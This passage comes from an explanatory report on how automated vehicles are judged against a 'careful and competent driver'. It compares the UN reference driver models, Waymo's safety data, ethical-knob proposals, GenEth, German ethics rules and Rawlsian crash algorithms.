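In the first model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding, and the braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach full force. According to Wang and colleagues, the model's developers set these values using emergency braking tests with trained drivers. Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives no reasons for the values, and that some of the background explaining and justifying them comes from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. The association is an industry body, and participants in the British workshops strongly opposed letting industry set its own standard.

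The second model uses fuzzy logic, which treats danger as a matter of degree. It calculates two scores between 0 and 1, one for how far the situation departs from careful driving and one for how close a crash is. While the crash score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the first score, so a first score of 0.5 produces braking of 2 m/s². Once the crash score rises above zero, the model can brake harder.

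These settings determine which crashes count as preventable. Suppose a driver travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, suddenly sees an obstacle 35 metres ahead and can brake at 7.6 m/s². If full braking begins as soon as the driver has reacted,

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

The second part is 18.3 metres for everyone in this example, so only the reaction time varies.

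| Reaction time | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 s | 31 m | Stops 4 m short |
| 1.15 s | 37 m | Hits the obstacle at 22 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 43 m | Hits it at 40 km/h |
| 1.6 s | 45 m | Hits it at 44 km/h |

The crash is preventable only if the reference driver reacts in under a second. The 1.15-second row uses the sum of the first model's two delays. The last row uses 1.6 seconds, which respondents to the British call for evidence said courts treat as a reasonable response time for a human driver. An AV that reacts in 0.3 seconds could easily stop, but the rule does not require it to stop if the reference driver takes 1.6 seconds.

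Small details can change the result. If the driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds also needs 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, as in the first model, the stopping distance rises to about 36 metres. The driver then hits the obstacle at about 11 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

Driving more slowly beforehand can matter as much as reacting quickly. A driver who had already slowed to 50 km/h because the view was poor would stop in about 34 metres, even with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Wang and colleagues distinguish being careful, which means recognising risk in time, from being competent, which means handling the car well. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) makes a similar case for the second model. Earlier models could only brake fully or do nothing, whereas good drivers slow gently to avoid emergencies. In the paper's comparison,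 anticipation greatly reduced the number of scenarios that counted as unpreventable.

### How the models compare with real drivers

Olleja and colleagues tested both models against real near-crashes. The recordings came from an American study that monitored more than 3,000 volunteers in their own cars for up to three years. Olleja's team selected 38 cases in which another car cut in and the driver braked just in time. They reconstructed both cars' movements, removed the driver's response so that the driver's car continued at a constant speed, and let each model take over.

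| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Crashed | 3 | 0 |

The first model typically braked half a second later than the human driver. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash, and the model failed to prevent three of these. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. A person can see that such a movement is urgent, but the model starts to react only after the car leaves the centre of its lane, and its reaction time is the same however fast the car moves. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model is neither competent nor careful.

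The second model had the opposite problem. It typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human, and in five cases more than 2 seconds earlier. Once, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Using it as the benchmark could require an AV to prevent crashes that even a very good human driver could not. A car that drove this way might also annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

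The crash comparison puts the models at a greater disadvantage than it seems to, because the researchers included only cases in which the human avoided a crash, so no model could have done better. They also excluded distracted drivers and those who steered to avoid a crash. The difference in timing is harder to dismiss. The volunteers were ordinary drivers, and two-thirds of those in the 38 cases were under 35, yet most of them braked sooner than a model that is supposed to represent a better-than-average driver. But 38 cases of one kind of manoeuvre cannot show how either model performs in other situations.

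### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo has developed a different reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents someone who is sober, alert and already looking in the right direction. Olleja and colleagues explain that this driver expects other road users to behave in certain ways and responds when something surprising changes those beliefs. Its reaction time can therefore depend on how the situation develops, unlike that of the first UN model. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering this approach for future benchmarks.

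An attentive driver can still be careless, for example by driving too fast or too near a cyclist. Because the NIEON driver is fully attentive, it is a demanding benchmark for responding to a hazard, but a regulator would need something else to judge how the car got into the situation.

Waymo's record on public roads is impressive, but it doesn't show whether its cars meet the standard of a careful and competent driver. The British consultation cites the company's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody behind the wheel by January 2025. Compared with human drivers, they had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for crashes that injured cyclists and motorcyclists. A separate analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for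 bodily injury.

These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers in the American cities where they operate. The department warns that the figures may not apply to other companies or to Britain. The figures also do not show how the cars compare with a careful and competent driver, since much of the improvement could come from removing drunk and distracted driving. A model like NIEON is needed to estimate how many crashes a consistently careful human would have had on the same roads, and the estimate would depend on the model's assumptions.

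### Who bears the risk

The standard is much less specific about how an AV should divide risk among people. Both UN models can only brake, so they don't cover the choice between hitting one person and swerving towards another. When a crash is unpreventable, the system must reduce its severity, but the models don't specify whose injuries matter most if it cannot reduce everyone's.

Britain's draft principles go further. Under the sixth, an AV should minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group and minimise potential harm. Under the seventh, it should be considerate towards people at greater risk, such as pedestrians, cyclists and children. Both developed from an earlier proposal for a principle on equality and fairness, which 85% of respondents to that question supported. Many respondents wanted AVs to improve safety for every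 group of road users, not just on average.

The two principles can conflict. In this report's opening cyclist example, the close pass carried a total risk of 0.80 thousandths, all of it borne by the cyclist. The wide pass carried a total of 0.88 but left the cyclist with only 0.16. An AV that minimises total harm would pass closely, while one that is considerate to the cyclist would move over. Under the Highway Code, drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and wait if they cannot. The first draft principle requires AVs to follow the Code, so in this case an existing rule already sets how much inconvenience and risk other people should accept for the cyclist's safety.

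No such rule covers every choice. Awad and colleagues' two AV programs save the same number of lives but divide the remaining deaths differently between passengers and cyclists. Neither increases deaths in either group, so both could satisfy a ban on disproportionate increases in risk. Yet one gives passengers nearly all the benefit. A regulator choosing between them would have to decide how to share a reduction in risk, which the draft does not do.

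The standard is even harder to apply to forced-choice collisions. Driving examiners do not test which of two pedestrians a candidate would hit, and a court that excuses a driver's panicked swerve has not endorsed it as a rule for others. Some drivers in the Leicester workshops expected a careful and competent AV to "manage moral decisions". The standard can require the car to slow down early enough to make such decisions rare, but it does not determine what the car should do when one arises.

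## Following chosen individuals: the owner, the expert, the admired person

The careful and competent driver is imaginary, so nobody can ask that driver whether a car should risk its passenger to save a child, but real people can be asked. Some researchers would ask the car's owner, and others would ask experts in ethics. A third proposal is for the machine to learn from people whom others admire.

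### The car as its owner's proxy

The philosopher Jason Millar imagines an AV approaching a narrow tunnel when a child falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), Millar argues that for the passenger this is an end-of-life decision, like a dying patient's choice about resuscitation. Such questions have no single right answer, and doctors leave them to the patient. An elderly passenger might always want to die in the child's place, while most people might prefer not to swerve. Millar considers both choices reasonable.

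In medicine, a proxy makes decisions on a patient's behalf. Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, extends the idea to devices, which many people think of as morally neutral. On this account, an AV in the tunnel case acts as a proxy for whoever chose its response. If an engineer chose it without asking the passenger, the car may kill a child whom the passenger would have died to save. Millar calls this paternalism, which medicine has rejected on ethical grounds.

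Under this argument, a car need not consult its passenger about everything. A nurse who has a patient's consent to a course of treatment can choose the drugs without asking again. Millar uses this example in a later paper, *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable paternalism. The more a design choice could harm users or limit their autonomy, the stronger the case for asking them.

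The same paper cites a poll on the tunnel case in which 77% of participants denied that engineers had the moral authority to decide. But those participants split almost evenly over whether users or policymakers should decide, so the poll is better evidence against leaving the decision to engineers than for leaving it to owners. The medical comparison is also limited because a patient who refuses resuscitation does not endanger a child.

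### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe a control that would give passengers this choice. In its simplest form it has three settings. An altruistic car always sacrifices its passenger to save other people, an egoistic car always saves its passenger even if other people die, and an impartial car minimises the number of deaths.

Real cars deal in probabilities, so the full version turns continuously. Its position, *x*, is the weight on the passenger's life, from 0 to 1, and other people's lives get the rest. For one passenger and one pedestrian,

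cost of swerving = *x* × (chance that swerving kills the passenger)

cost of continuing = (1 − *x*) × (chance that continuing kills the pedestrian)

The car takes the cheaper option. If several people are at risk on one side, the software multiplies that side's cost by their number.

| Setting *x* | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it continues | Cost of swerving | Cost of continuing | Choice |
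|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50% | 90% | **0.30** | 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.60 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | **0.28** | Continue |
| 0.50 | 50% | 70% | **0.25** | 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | **0.05** | Continue |

At a setting of 0.60, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as the pedestrian's, so the car swerves only if the pedestrian's risk is more than 1.5 times the passenger's. At 0.95, the pedestrian's risk has to be more than 19 times the passenger's, so the car in the last row kills the pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. A legislator could set that limit by capping *x*, and a manufacturer whose knob went past the cap would be liable along with the passenger.

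The knob has no effect when the passenger is not in danger. If the car must choose between several pedestrians and one passer-by, it minimises deaths whatever the setting. The owner therefore never ranks strangers, and the car does not use the preferences about age and status in the Moral Machine data.

Contissa and colleagues' main argument for the knob is legal. Many legal systems have a defence called necessity, which excuses a driver who kills someone when that is the only way to stay alive. A programmer who writes the same choice into a car is in no danger, so the defence may not apply. Letting the passenger choose gives the decision back to a person whose life is at stake and who can be held responsible for it. The passenger might still have to pay compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for selfish settings.

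The argument is weaker than it looks, because the defence normally requires a present danger, and someone who turns a knob before setting off is not yet in danger. Contissa and colleagues say only that the defence may apply, since the passenger had this danger in mind when choosing. They also accept that a person who selects the outcome in advance cannot claim to have let people die rather than killed them, as a human driver who stays on course can.

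Owners would also have to know their own values quite precisely. In the first row of the table, the car swerves at 0.60 but would continue at 0.65, and few people could say which of those numbers matches their view.

Contissa and colleagues intend the knob for unavoidable accidents, but a car could use the same weights in ordinary traffic. In the example of the cyclist and the oncoming car, an impartial setting makes the car pass close to the cyclist. The car moves over only if its passenger sets *x* below about 0.44, which means valuing their own life at less than four-fifths of anyone else's. The knob has no setting for a passenger who wants the danger shared more equally.

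### Recording an owner's values

Other designs would store more than one number. The computer scientist Dirk Riehle wanted drivers to encode their values in a program that would decide as they would have. In *The Argument For a Moral Machine in Autonomous Driving*, Riehle objects to people escaping responsibility for their actions by handing those actions to a machine. The companies Riehle approached turned the project down, arguing that nobody would buy a car that asks its owner whether they value their own life above a grandmother's or three children's.

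Riehle thinks robotaxis may change this. A taxi company can use its contract with passengers to limit what it owes if they die, but it has no contract with pedestrians, so sacrificing the passenger could be cheaper. Passengers would want a say, and they could carry their values on a phone that the taxi reads at the start of the ride.

*Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) proposes letting users pick an ethical theory on the car's screen. The six settings, which include utilitarianism, altruism and egoism, each order the same eight concerns about harm to oneself and others differently. If no safe manoeuvre exists, the car checks the available manoeuvres against the user's theory and stored legal requirements, and takes the one that satisfies the most constraints. The researchers want the law to limit the user's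 choice, but counting constraints would not guarantee this, because a manoeuvre that breaks a legal requirement could still be chosen if it satisfied enough other constraints. The software would need to discard illegal manoeuvres first.

All of these exist only as designs. A knob would be easy to add to a planner that already has adjustable weights for the car's own risk and other people's, as some simulated planners do. Each user would need to provide one number or, at most, answer a short questionnaire. The car would also have to estimate, within a fraction of a second, everyone's chance of dying, and the owner cannot supply those estimates.

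### A rule from cases that ethicists agree on

An owner may never have thought about these questions, but ethicists study them professionally. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a program called GenEth that turns ethicists' verdicts on particular cases into a general rule. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) argue that ethicists often agree about cases even when they can't agree on a theory. They also expect people to agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

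In their driving example, software can take control of a car from its human driver. In Case 1, an object blocks the lane and the driver steers into a clear one. In Case 2, the lane ahead is clear, but the driver keeps drifting out of it. The ethicist lists the duties involved and scores how far each action satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) each duty.

| | Preventing a collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
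|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Case 1: leave the driver alone (preferred) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Preferred minus other** | **0** | **0** | **2** |
| Case 2: take control (preferred) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2: leave the driver alone | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Preferred minus other** | **0** | **2** | **−2** |

GenEth works with the differences in bold. It also reverses their signs to get an example of a wrong answer for each case. A rule consists of one or more clauses that set minimum differences, and an action counts as preferable if it satisfies at least one clause. The program starts with a clause loose enough to accept everything, then raises the minimums until the clause rejects every wrong answer. If this also excludes a right answer, the program adds another clause that accepts it.

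After Case 1 the rule is

autonomy difference ≥ −1

The right answer has a difference of 2 and passes, and the wrong one has −2 and fails. But in Case 2 the right answer has an autonomy difference of −2, so the program has to revise the rule:

(lane difference ≥ −1 and autonomy difference ≥ −1) or lane difference ≥ 1

In effect, the software leaves the driver alone unless taking over would clearly keep the car in its lane better. In Case 3 the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, so the duties to obey the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm also apply. The ethicist would leave this driver alone, and the rule already gives that answer, so the program doesn't change the rule.

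After six cases, the rule has five clauses and still has gaps. Any action that does better at staying in lane satisfies one clause, whatever else it does. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the software could steer back. Steering back satisfies the lane clause, while leaving the driver alone satisfies a clause about preventing harm, so the two count as equally good under the rule. An ethicist who spotted this could add the case and run the program again. Such a fault is much easier to find by reading a five-clause rule than by reading a neural network, and Anderson and Anderson can also trace each clause to the cases that produced it.

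In a test of GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 questions about driving and three other fields. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned its rules from. Eight questions were about driving, and only two of those were new to the program, so the test provides very little evidence of how well the driving rule handles unfamiliar situations.

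The method needs little data. MedEthEx, an earlier medical program by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, needed four cases to produce a rule covering all 18 combinations of three duties. Most of the effort goes into scoring, since someone has to decide whether a violation scores −2 or −1, and a car would have to make the same assessment from its sensors. Anderson and Anderson released GenEth as free software, but its driving rule covers only when to overrule a human driver. In an AV with nobody driving, the duty to respect the driver's autonomy would no longer apply, and the ethicists would have to start again with new cases.

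In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Anderson and Anderson also recommend keeping a human involved where people have not agreed on the ethics. This is sensible in a hospital, but a car about to crash has no time to consult anyone. Their method therefore suits overtaking and speeding better than the tunnel case. They would hold a machine's designers and builders responsible for its unethical behaviour, whereas the knob would shift much of that responsibility to the passenger.

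### What philosophers think of ordinary driving

Researchers can also infer what experts value from how they rate whole stories. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy to test the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model. According to the model, people judge behaviour by combining their views of the person's character and intentions (emphasised by virtue ethics), the act itself (deontology) and the outcome (utilitarianism).

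In one story, a caring or abusive parent is late driving a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash. In the other, a man who is kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the vet and obeys or ignores a stop sign. Each story had eight versions. Participants read one version of each story and rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10.

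Obeying the rule raised the average rating by 2.7 points, good character by about 2 and a good outcome by 1.1. Character and obedience also reinforced each other:

| | Broke the rule | Obeyed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bad character | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Good character | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Pflanzer and colleagues expected utilitarians to give more weight to outcomes and deontologists to rules, but found no such differences. NC State's press release quotes one of the researchers as saying that the findings can be generalised because philosophers of every school reached the same conclusions. That goes too far, because only 37 participants counted as deontologists. The story about the cat also produced no significant effects, so the agreement is mostly about a parent at a yellow light.

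The follow-up with 457 ethicists gives more reason for caution. Cecchini and colleagues presented slightly adapted versions of the same two stories as either video or text. Ethicists who watched the videos rated drivers who obeyed the rules 1.7 points higher than those who broke them, but ethicists who read the text rated the rule-breakers 1.4 points higher. The researchers have no convincing explanation for this reversal. A designer would have made obeying the rules the most important factor based on the 2025 ratings, but penalised it based on the later text ratings.

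Neither team has turned its ratings into software for a car. Pflanzer and colleagues suggest giving each component a weight and a value between 0 and 1. But participants knew how each journey had ended, while a car has to act on expected risk. A car also has no character, so Cecchini and colleagues suggest using its driving style as a substitute, such as how hard it brakes or whether it lets others go first at a junction. The experiments did not test this. They showed bad character through cruelty to a child or a dog, which gives an engineer no information about braking. A usable dataset would need many more traffic situations, described by risk rather than outcome. The researchers plan to test wider populations in several languages.

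### Learning from admired people

Virtue ethics holds that the right act is the one a virtuous person would perform. Aristotle's model was the practically wise person, whose experience makes them good at seeing what a situation requires. The philosopher Julia Annas compares becoming virtuous with learning tennis or the piano. Beginners follow instructions and watch more skilled people, and gradually come to act from their own understanding. Driving fits this picture well, because good drivers recognise when they should let someone else go first, even though nobody can list every such occasion.

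Exemplarism, a version of virtue ethics developed by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, starts from how words like "water" work. People used the word correctly for centuries, by pointing at water, before anyone knew its chemistry. Zagzebski thinks we similarly identify good people by admiring them, and then study them to find out what their goodness consists of. This offers an answer to the problem of who should choose the car's role model, because road users would do so by admiring some drivers and not others. They wouldn't need to define good driving first.

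Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, translate this into a formal logic that can represent what people believe and do over time. Their definitions build on one another:

- A learner *admires* someone else's action if it pleases the learner, who believes that its effects were good overall.
- A person is an *exemplar* for the learner after causing admiration at least *n* times.
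- A *trait* pairs a type of situation with a type of action. The person must have acted that way in at least *m* situations, and the trait covers whatever those situations have in common.
- The learner *adopts* any trait it believes an exemplar has, and from then on performs that action whenever the situation arises.

A virtuous person is then someone whom at least *n* others treat as an exemplar, and a virtue is a trait that at least *n* virtuous people share. But the formula for a virtue omits the requirement that these people be virtuous, so taken literally it would make any widespread habit, such as speeding, a virtue.

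The researchers tried the definitions in a small simulation of a market. A seller truthfully describes one item as new and another as old while a second agent watches. The watcher generalises from these two cases and answers truthfully when asked about a third item. The program took 3.6 seconds to work this out. The researchers told the program in advance that the seller was an exemplar, so they tested how the watcher learns a trait but not how it finds someone worth learning from.

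That missing step is the difficult one. To admire an action, the machine must already have numbers for how good its effects were, and Govindarajulu and colleagues don't specify where those numbers come from. Zagzebski's theory is appealing partly because admiration comes before any definition of the good, but the formal version requires something close to a definition first. An engineer could avoid this problem by having people choose whom to admire and giving the machine their choices, as in the simulation.

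A machine that generalises from a few cases may pick out the wrong features. Suppose a car records an admired driver waiting behind a cyclist on a narrow bridge and again before a blind bend. The driver waited because passing was unsafe, but both scenes also show a car behind a cyclist. A machine that picked out that feature would learn to wait behind every cyclist, even on a clear road. To learn when to pass, it would also need examples of the same driver overtaking, and perhaps the driver's reasons.

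To build such a car, developers would need other road users, including cyclists and pedestrians, to nominate drivers they admire, and would then need to record those drivers in many situations. The closest existing proposal is the Dutch driving-examiner standard, but there an authority makes the choice and admiration plays no part. So far, one working machine has been built from the formal theory of exemplars, the honest market trader, and Govindarajulu and colleagues call their formalisation "embryonic".

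## Starting from moral theory or law and using human data as a check

The plan to learn from admired people works only if people admire the right ones. Leben doubts that they do in *Ethics for Robots* (2019). A respected citizen of Aristotle's homeland would probably have kept slaves, and many people throughout history have grown up approving of torture and genocide. Leben concludes that engineers need a moral theory before they can say which human data matter, and Keeling wants designers to use the best moral theories. Others would start from law. On this view, rules come from theory or law, and human data can only test them or fill their gaps.

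### The case for working the rule out first

Designers can work out a rule through careful reasoning because, as Goodall pointed out, they write it long before any crash. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, notes that the same applies to rules for everyday decisions such as following distances.

A theory also supplies reasons. The Osnabrück model put the boy's value 0.64 above the man's, but a designer can't tell from that number whether the gap should hold in a new situation. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) mentions a historical version of the argument, that people abolished the slave trade and emancipated women partly by reasoning against intuitions that nearly everyone shared.

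The law already settles many of the decisions a car must make. Right-of-way rules, for example, determine who goes first at a junction without anyone having to compare the value of two journeys, and road users plan around these rules.

Starting from moral theory is difficult because theories disagree. In the trolley case, utilitarians would divert the trolley, some deontologists would not, and strict egalitarians should presumably toss a coin to give all six people the same chance. Officials could therefore pick the theory that suits them. Savulescu and colleagues add that most theories rest partly on intuitions about cases, so ignoring the public's intuitions means relying on those of a few philosophers. Poszler, who helped design the risk planner described by Geisslinger and colleagues, says in a press release on Presseportal that relying on traditional theories alone did not work, because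 in many traffic situations every option violated some principle.

### Germany's ethics rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules. A former constitutional court judge chaired its 14 members, who included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Under their rules, cars should drive defensively enough to keep dilemmas from arising. If harm is unavoidable, cars must protect people ahead of animals and property. Rule 9 covers choices between people:

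- The car may not distinguish between them by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The ban on using personal features rules out the preference for sparing the young that the Moral Machine recorded. The commission bases its reasoning on constitutional law, which gives each person a dignity that the state may not trade away. On that view, the ban would hold even if 95% of people wanted to spare a child, just as a popular vote would not justify torturing a prisoner.

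The provisions on numbers are harder to reconcile. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane, because sacrificing the innocent people on board would treat them as mere instruments. The commission accepts this ruling but distinguishes it from the case of a programmer who writes a rule long before any crash, without knowing who the victims will be. It compares such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand, so even those it harms had reason to want it.

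This argument requires the program to reduce every road user's risk equally, which is a demanding condition. Suppose a rule of hitting as few people as possible cuts the yearly risk of people who usually walk in groups from 10 in a million to 5, but cuts the risk of people who usually walk alone only from 10 to 9. (These figures are invented.) Everyone gains, but not equally, so the condition is not met. If the solitary walkers' risk rose to 11 instead, they would have no reason to accept the rule, and the comparison with vaccination would fail.

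The commission also refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Saving as many as possible seems reasonable if all of them are already in danger, such as when a car without brakes will hit either three people or one, all standing in its path. But the members could not agree on this case and asked for more research.

The rule protecting uninvolved people applies most clearly to someone on the pavement. A car may not mount the pavement and hit that person to save its passenger. But the rule does not define involvement, so it is unclear whether it protects a cyclist, who takes part in traffic but creates little danger for anyone else. It also does not settle a choice between two drivers on a collision course, since both are involved. The commission does say that passengers have no duty to die for others.

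Rule 8 casts doubt on deciding in advance at all. A human driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully under German law but may not be culpable, because a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. The commission thinks that programmers cannot turn such judgements into general rules, and that no program for choosing between one life and another could be ethically beyond question. The designer's extra time therefore helps less than it first appears to, because the designer doesn't know the details of the actual case.

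### What became law

Parts of these rules are now binding. The German federal government's bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), required an AV to have an accident-avoidance system that aims to avoid and reduce damage. The system must give human life the highest priority when it has to choose between different kinds of harm. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

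The act took effect in July 2021. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, reports that the act's sections still governed AVs in May 2026. They may drive only in areas the authorities have approved, and few were on German roads, so the provisions have had little practical testing.

Under the bill, a car may not favour a child over a pensioner, but the clause on accidents mentions neither the number of victims nor people uninvolved in the risk. A manufacturer therefore has to look elsewhere in German law to find out whether its car may favour three people over one.

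The bill is more specific about ordinary driving. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and the car could pass it only by illegally crossing a solid line. The bill requires the car to enter a safe state, usually by stopping, and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who approves or rejects it. This preserves some of the flexibility of human drivers while keeping a person responsible for each exception.

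### A crash rule from behind the veil of ignorance

John Rawls thought that people behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing who they would turn out to be, would choose maximin, the rule that does the best it can for the worst-off person. Leben applies maximin to each person's chance of surviving a crash. The car finds the lowest survival chance under each manoeuvre, then takes the manoeuvre for which that lowest chance is highest. A utilitarian car would instead add up the chances under each manoeuvre and take the one with the highest total.

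| | First person survives | Second person survives | Sum | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.9 | 0.1 | **1.0** | 0.1 |
| Option B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | **0.4** |

The utilitarian car takes option A because it saves one person on average, compared with 0.9 for option B. Leben's car takes option B because it gives everyone at least a 40% chance of survival.

With more people, the difference can be large. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes and continues, each pedestrian has a 0.05 chance of surviving and the passenger 0.99. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 0.01 chance and each pedestrian 0.99. Under Leben's rule, the car continues towards the pedestrians because the lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if it continues and 0.01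 if it swerves. On average, 1.19 people survive if it continues, compared with 3.97 if it swerves. Swapping the 0.05 and the 0.01 would reverse the decision, and a car's estimates in an emergency are unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish the two.

Leben replies that any rule will seem counterintuitive in some cases if a machine follows it consistently, and that people who did not know their place in the crash might accept this one. The second reply is open to challenge. Suppose you are equally likely to be either person in the table. Option A gives you a 50% chance of surviving and option B gives you 45%, so if you only want to live, you should choose A. Savulescu and colleagues interpret the veil of ignorance this way and conclude that it supports saving the greater number. They also cite a psychological study in which people's choices behind the veil often matched utilitarian ones.

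Leben rejects this calculation because it lets benefits to many people outweigh terrible harm to one, who could reasonably object. The dispute is therefore about whether people behind the veil may gamble on the odds. Leben also argues more generally that morality exists to solve the problem of cooperation between self-interested beings, and that protecting the worst-off person solves it best. Readers who don't accept that account of morality have less reason to accept the rule. Keeling rejects Leben's answer in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017).

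Leben has since changed how the rule breaks ties, so that the number of people harmed counts, but only when the harms are equal. In a choice between killing one person and killing five, the worst-off person dies either way. The original version set aside all the tied deaths at once, which left only unharmed people on both sides, so the car chose at random. The 2019 version sets aside one death from each option and compares the next-worst-off person, who dies if the car kills five and survives if it kills one, so the car kills one.

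Another difficulty is that Leben would use a person's age, if the car can detect it, to estimate their risk of death. Suppose a child would have a 0.6 chance of surviving an impact and an old man 0.3. If the car must hit one of them, the rule would have it hit the child. This reverses the public's preference for sparing the young, and German regulators might well treat it as weighing people by a personal feature. A designer could avoid this by assuming an average age for everyone, as Leben already suggests for cases where the car can't detect age.

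Leben expects a utilitarian car to have fewer collisions overall and a Rawlsian one to have fewer fatal collisions, and suggests testing this by simulating millions of encounters. The test would use crash data to estimate survival, so it could check the consequences of each rule but could not show which pattern of injury is fairer.

### Sharing out everyday risk

Protecting the worst-off person is easier to accept in ordinary traffic, where nobody has to die. Dietrich and Weisswange tried this rule on a Honda research car with partly automated motorway driving. For each manoeuvre, their software predicts the loss to every nearby vehicle in safety, comfort and progress. It then chooses the manoeuvre whose largest loss to any one vehicle is smallest.

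In one scene from a real drive, a car in the right-hand lane was coming up behind a slow truck. Suppose, using invented costs, that if the automated car stays in its lane, its cost is 1 and the other car's is 5, because the other car has to brake. If the automated car moves left, the cost to each is 2. A selfish car would stay in its lane, but a fair one would move left because that lowers the highest cost from 5 to 2. In a second scene, the automated car was overtaking a truck when a faster car came up behind, and the rule could require the automated car to brake and move into a gap on the right.

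The second scene shows that the method favours drivers who speed. The software can't measure what speed another driver wants, so it uses the highest speed it has observed that driver reach. A driver who speeds therefore appears to need a clear road more, and everyone else makes way. The researchers also picked the two scenes to illustrate the effect, so the scenes show that the method can run on a car but give little evidence of how fair it would be over thousands of kilometres.

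Dietrich and Weisswange considered two other principles. Strict equality would require manoeuvres that leave everyone with similar prospects, which are rarely possible in traffic. Minimising total cost could endanger one driver for small benefits to many.

Applied to the invented risks of overtaking a cyclist, their principle favours the wide pass, because the greatest risk to anyone is 0.36 thousandths, compared with 0.80 for the cyclist in a close pass. A third option, waiting behind the cyclist, would replace most of the danger with delay. To compare waiting with passing, the car needs a figure for how many seconds of one person's time are worth a given risk to another, and the principle does not provide one. Theory determines how their car divides the costs, but the human driving data behind its cost functions still influence how large each cost is.

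### Collective reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine work "useless" and found it outrageous to let preferences decide who dies. Savulescu and colleagues agree that popularity can't justify a rule, since many people would also favour compatriots over foreigners. But they think public views deserve some weight, because widely shared intuitions can be evidence about what is right and a democratic policy needs a connection to the public. They propose a procedure for deciding which preferences to use.

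It adapts reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting one's judgements about cases and one's general principles until they fit together. The collective version has four steps:

1. Gather data on what the public prefers.
2. Screen out unreliable answers. People should have understood the question and had time to think, the sample should represent the population, and the results should not depend on wording, question order or mood. Where possible, researchers should also compare what people say with what they do.
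3. Test the remaining preferences against several serious moral theories, along with existing principles and guidelines.
4. Deliberate and recommend a policy, which then goes through the democratic process.

In Rawls's reflective equilibrium, people repeatedly revise both their moral judgements and their principles. In the collective version, deliberators go through fewer rounds and mostly revise the public's preferences, by qualifying or discarding them. They may give more weight to a theory that captures public opinion well, but they do not try to revise the theories, because a government cannot wait for philosophers to agree before it sets policy.

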